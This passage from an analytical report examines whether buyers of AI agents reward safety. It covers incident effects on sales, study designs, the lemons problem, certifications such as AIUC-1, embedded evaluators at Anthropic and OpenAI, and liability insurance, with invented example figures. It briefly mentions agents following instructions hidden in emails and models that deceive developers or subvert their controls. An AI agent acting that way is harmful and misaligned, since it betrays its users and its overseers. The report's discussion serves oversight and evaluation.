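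A company choosing its first agent doesn't face these costs, so incidents should affect new sales more than renewals. A vendor that cites high retention after an incident is leaving out the prospective customers, who could most easily go elsewhere.

Some companies spread their work across vendors instead. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise in another VentureBeat survey ran three orchestration platforms, which coordinate agents' work. Companies wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, and they also doubted vendors' security and handling of permissions.

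Using three platforms costs a company more, but makes it cheaper to leave any one of them. The company can also respond to an incident by moving risky work to another vendor without cancelling a contract, so even a strong response may not show up as a lost customer. The same survey found Anthropic well ahead among the platforms that companies were considering next. The survey was published three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, though companies may have answered before they heard about it.

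### How a study could identify the effect

A good study would compare customers of an affected vendor with similar customers of an unaffected one, before and after a security incident is disclosed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that changed for both groups, such as the economy or progress in AI.

For example, researchers could measure the share of actions that agents took without human approval. The comparison for OpenAI's July disclosure might look like this, using invented figures.

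| | Month before | Days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| Google's customers | 28% | 26% | −2 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 4 points.

That would be right if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months. They can also repeat the calculation for dates on which nothing happened. If it often produces falls of 4 points on those dates too, the July result is weak evidence of an effect.

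The harder problem is that Google's customers also hear about OpenAI's disclosure. If it caused the 2-point fall among Google's customers, the full effect on OpenAI's customers was 6 points, and the study missed a third of it. The comparison measures how much more the affected vendor's customers react, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether better safety would win customers from rivals. It can't measure how much an incident slows the whole industry.

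Researchers could estimate the industry-wide effect by comparing tasks. News of a break-in should make companies more careful with agents that can reach outside systems than with agents that only sort documents. If approval requirements rose at every vendor for the first kind but not the second, fear of a similar incident would be a likely cause.

In the summer of 2026, there was little time to compare affected customers with unaffected ones. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI, so from 30 July its customers were no longer an unaffected group, and within a week neither were Meta's. Nine days is too short to study changes in contracts but long enough to study changes in permission settings, which a company can make in an afternoon.

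Contract expiry dates offer a better test, because companies set them long before they know about any incident. Researchers could compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal in the two months before an incident was disclosed with those whose contracts came up in the two months after. The groups should be much alike, except that only the second had heard the news when deciding whether to renew. Seasonal differences could still skew the results, so researchers should make the same comparison for other vendors and other years.

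The study would need a lot of data if few customers leave. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 97% to 95%, it would need about 1,500 renewals in each group. Detecting a fall to 90% would take only about 190 in each group. Large vendors have enough customers, and a payments company that can see many vendors' sales might too.

Researchers could also study companies that already use several vendors. If a company used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on 21 July, researchers could check whether it moved work from one to the other over the next nine days. Because the comparison is within one company, differences in size, industry or attitude to risk couldn't explain the result. But such companies can move work easily, so the result might not apply to a company with one vendor and a three-year contract.

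The researchers should record all five responses for each company: whether it renewed, what it newly bought, how much of its agents' work people approved, what it spent on safeguards, and whether any of these changed. Vendors hold the contracts and often the logs, but they have little reason to publish evidence that incidents cost them money. An insurer might have more reason to publish. It would want to know whether its clients restrict their agents after hearing of an incident, because that affects how many claims it must pay.

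## Whether buyers can tell a trustworthy product from one that only claims to be

In the earlier budget for a safety programme, nearly four-fifths of the return had to come from customers who bought more because the developer was safer. Those customers have to be able to tell that the developer is safer. A retailer can rarely tell from its own records how often an agent does something disastrous, so it has to rely on what the seller or somebody else tells it.

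### Careful and careless sellers

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them. Akerlof wrote about used cars, but the argument applies equally well to agents. Suppose a retailer is choosing between two refund agents that look alike, one from a careful developer and one from a careless developer. An incident would cost the retailer $2m, and the yearly chance of one is 1% with the careful developer's agent and 4.5% with the other.

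| Per customer per year | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the retailer before incidents | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Average loss from incidents | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Value after incidents | $130,000 | $60,000 |
| Developer's cost | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If retailers could tell the agents apart, both developers could make a profit, and the careful one could make more. If retailers can't, and think each agent is equally likely to be the careful one, they will pay at most $95,000 for either. At that price the careful developer loses $5,000 per customer, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Once retailers realize that only careless agents are left, they pay no more than $60,000. Some retailers would have paid $130,000 for the careful agent but can no longer buy it.

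The careful developer could survive if retailers believed that at least 57% of agents were careful, because the average price would then cover its costs. It would still make $50,000 less per customer than its careless rival. Klein and Leffler's remedy, the prospect of repeat business, works only if customers eventually find out which developer was careless.

A developer could try to prove that it is careful. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a signal, such as a job applicant's degree, can distinguish good candidates from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. Here, convincing retailers that an agent is careful raises its price from $60,000 to $130,000. A careless developer will buy any certificate that costs it less than $70,000 per customer, while a careful one can afford up to $30,000 per customer. If anyone can get the certificate for $20,000 by filling in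 forms, both developers will get it and retailers won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

Real tests are somewhere in between, because some careless agents pass. If 95% of careful agents pass a test and 60% of careless ones do, a pass raises the chance that an agent is careful from 50% to 61%. Retailers will then pay up to about $102,900, which keeps the careful developer in business if the test costs it less than $2,900 per customer. But if 80% of careless agents pass, retailers will pay only $98,000 and the careful developer still leaves, even though a pass makes it more likely that an agent is careful.

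### What the available evidence covers

Companies that buy agents can ask for several kinds of evidence. The table covers the main ones.

| Evidence | What it covers | Who checks | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The seller's general controls, such as who can reach customers' data | An accounting firm that the seller chooses | The seller | How the agent behaves |
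| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | An accredited certification body | The organisation | Whether a particular agent is safe |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent's controls and its resistance to attack | The company behind AIUC-1, and an auditor it has accredited | The seller | Agents, tools and uses outside the agreed scope |
| System card | A model's abilities and risks, usually at release | The developer, often with outside testers | The developer | The customer's own set-up |
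| Customer's own tests | The agent in the customer's systems | The customer | The customer | Rare failures, and attacks its staff didn't think of |

A SOC 2 report follows rules set by the professional body for American accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that neither covers agent-specific risks such as prompt injection. A seller could therefore have a clean report even if its agent follows instructions hidden in emails. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't fill this gap because it applies to the organisation, not the agent.

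In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents. It has more than 50 controls and requires an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The results are much closer to what the retailer wants to know. According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard, an auditor must review the agent's live code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

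Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sees several weaknesses in AIUC-1. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The seller also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Above all, AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

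AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes losses they have insured. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses this in the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, whose summary describes the tester as having "skin in the game". The insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and if other insurers there bear most of each loss, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test.

The speed of certification is also hard to interpret. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, told AI News that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements, and that one customer's agent for property enquiries was certified in four weeks. Perhaps ElevenLabs had already done most of the work, or perhaps the requirements are easy to meet. By Spence's reasoning, buyers would need to know how long a careless seller would have taken, and nobody has published that. Zeltser advises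 buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model version the auditor examined, and to request the latest quarterly results.

System cards are the reports that developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that its cards include summaries of outside tests. OpenAI offers to pay every outside tester, whatever the result, though some decline. It also reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. When no problem is reported, a buyer therefore can't tell whether the testers found none or the finding was left out.

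Many of these tests also cover situations that a retailer hopes never to face. Anthropic told VentureBeat that its alignment tests put models in difficult, high-stakes simulations "rather than ordinary use cases". A buyer's agent also includes the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of that software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

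Customers can avoid that problem by running their own tests. Sure proposes a framework in which a company defines what the agent may do, tests it in normal and hostile scenarios, and then repeats the same request under changed conditions. For example, the retailer could request a $600 refund without the required approval, confirm that the payment doesn't go out, then grant the approval and confirm that it does.

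Such tests are expensive to repeat at every company. If 1,000 retailers each spend $20,000 testing the same agent, they spend $20m in total, much of it answering the same questions. A shared audit would be cheaper, but it couldn't cover each retailer's permissions and records. Small buyers will probably test very little. Even buyers that test can miss problems, since around half of the organisations in VentureBeat's surveys had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail customers.

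### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the period just before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures as on the model. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies.

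Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in certain predefined categories. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

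An earlier review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some idea of how this might work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether that affected the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this partial disagreement. We don't know whether it would also allow a finding that threatened a product launch.

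Funding is a weaker point, because Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The company has promised a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December.

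OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

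Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who say the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot breaks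 Altman's promise but is still worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

The most useful term for outsiders may be the evaluators' right to disclose what the company withheld. If OpenAI could secretly remove evidence, readers would have to suspect every favourable report. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers can at least tell when a report has been heavily redacted.

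None of this helps the retailer much in choosing an agent. The evaluators mostly study whether models deceive their developers and whether the developers would notice, and they don't rank sellers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and offered companies a way to drop out quietly. These terms probably made it easier to get four rivals to take part, but buyers can't count dropping out against a company if they never hear about it.

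### Certificates that misled shoppers

Online shops faced a similar problem in the 2000s, and a company called TRUSTe sold them certificates to display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites were more trustworthy than uncertified ones. A certificate is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are.

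Neither shoppers nor TRUSTe could easily see how a site behaved, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

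Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covers more than 500,000 popular sites. Of the sites TRUSTe had certified, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. By these figures, an untrustworthy site was a little over twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the certificate. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but seeing the certificate should have made a shopper slightly more suspicious.

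This could happen even if the certificate made no site worse, because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change. TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so it would have lost customers if it had made its rules stricter.

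TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. Both claims could be true and certified sites could still be worse than average, if enough bad sites applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send people huge amounts of email without breaking TRUSTe's rules, though few shoppers would have known that.

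Edelman suggests that companies kept paying for such a certificate because people were slow to learn how far to trust it. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and their good name may have benefited the worse sites that joined later. The same could happen with AIUC-1, so the quality of its first customers isn't a good guide to the quality of later ones. Unlike shoppers, companies that buy agents have security staff who can read an audit report, but they may just want the certificate on file.

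Other schemes have worked better. Edelman found that certification by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, was a weak but positive sign of trustworthiness. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had someone recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

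This supports the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer. It also suggests that an honest auditor is not enough to ensure independence, because the old system in Gujarat also had rules against false reports.

Certification has also worked well when its backers lose money if it is wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry, and car insurers developed crash tests, as AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, often points out. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." US insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys and crashes cars. The institute found that drivers of cars it rated good in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars it rated poor. Unlike a car, however, an agent can change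 the week after its test if the developer updates it.

### Contracts and insurance

A seller can also back its claims with an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for certain losses that the buyer suffers. If both developers in the earlier example promised to cover every incident in full, either agent would be worth $150,000 to the retailer. The promise would cost the careful developer $20,000 a year on average and the careless one $90,000, so a full indemnity meets Spence's condition by itself. The careful developer could make $30,000 per customer and the careless one only $10,000, even if no retailer learned which was which.

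Most software contracts cap the seller's liability instead, often at about a year's fees. With a cap of $100,000, the same promise costs the careful developer $1,000 a year and the careless one $4,500. That difference is far too small to stop the careless developer from making the promise.

Sellers have good reasons to cap their liability. The customer decides what the agent can reach, and a retailer with a full indemnity might stop checking large refunds. One flaw could also harm every customer in the same week. Sellers have been more willing to cover risks they can estimate. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims.

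Companies can buy insurance for what the seller won't cover, but AI coverage has become less certain. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. A retailer can no longer assume that its general liability policy would cover its agent.

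Some insurers now write policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a start-up, sells cover through Lloyd's for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. ElevenLabs offers insurance for agents that have passed AIUC-1. An insurer that could tell safe agents from unsafe ones might quote the retailer these invented premiums for $2m of cover:

| | Careful developer's agent | Careless developer's agent |
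|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a claim | 1% | 4.5% |
| Average claims | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Insurer's expenses and profit | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Yearly premium | $30,000 | $135,000 |

A retailer that had to insure its agent would pay up to $120,000 for the careful developer's agent but only $15,000 for the careless developer's, which is less than that agent costs to supply. The retailer would only have to compare two prices, without understanding anything about AI safety.

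But the insurer has to know those percentages. To distinguish a 1% chance of a claim from a 4.5% chance with reasonable confidence, it would need a year of records from about 340 customers of each agent. If the developers replaced their models every three months, it would need records from about 1,360 customers of each version. An insurer without such data would have the same problem Akerlof described in buyers, and might charge $82,500 for both agents. The retailer would then pay no more than $67,500 for either, and the careful developer would again be out of business.

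A test like AIUC-1 could replace some of the missing data if its results predicted claims, but an insurer needs claims data to know whether they do.

Failures that happen together are expensive to insure, even when the insurer knows the odds. If 1,000 customers use the careful agent and their incidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth $20m, and will very rarely see more than 20. If every incident comes from one flaw that hits all the customers at once, average claims are still $20m a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $2bn. Keeping $2bn available, at a cost of 8% a year, would add $160,000 to each customer's premium, which is more than the agent is worth. Insurers can avoid this by limiting the total they will pay for one event, but that leaves customers uninsured against the event they most fear.

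### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet shown that assurance results for agents predict incidents the way crash-test ratings predict deaths. To test this, researchers could record the results for several hundred agents before companies deploy them, then count incidents for a year. If 6% of companies with uncertified agents and 3% of those with certified agents had a serious incident, a study would need about 750 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

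A simple count of incidents could mislead, because companies may give certified agents riskier work. A certified agent that makes payments could have more incidents than an uncertified one that looks up orders, even if it is much safer. The researchers would need to compare agents with similar permissions and count incidents per action. They should also compare agents that barely passed with agents that barely failed, since the certificate is probably the only large difference between them. If both groups had the same incident rate but the agents that passed sold for more, buyers would be paying for the certificate itself.

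It is easier to test whether buyers pay more for better results. Edelman notes that a website can show its certificate to a random subset of visitors and compare sales. An agent developer could similarly include its full audit results in a random half of its first proposals to prospective customers. It should track the refund limits customers set as well as the price they pay, since a customer might pay the same but let the agent do more.

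A higher price wouldn't be enough to show that safety pays. Edelman cites research in which certified merchants on comparison-shopping sites charged more without losing customers. If buyers pay extra for audit results that don't predict incidents, a developer earns more by investing in audits than in safety. If the results do predict incidents but buyers ignore them, the developer has to recover its spending on safety through lower insurance premiums and fewer claims.

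AIUC may be the first to have much of the data, because it both tests and insures agents. It could publish claims per agent alongside test scores, which would show whether agents that scored well had fewer claims. To show whether certified agents did better than uncertified ones, it would also need records on agents that failed or never applied.
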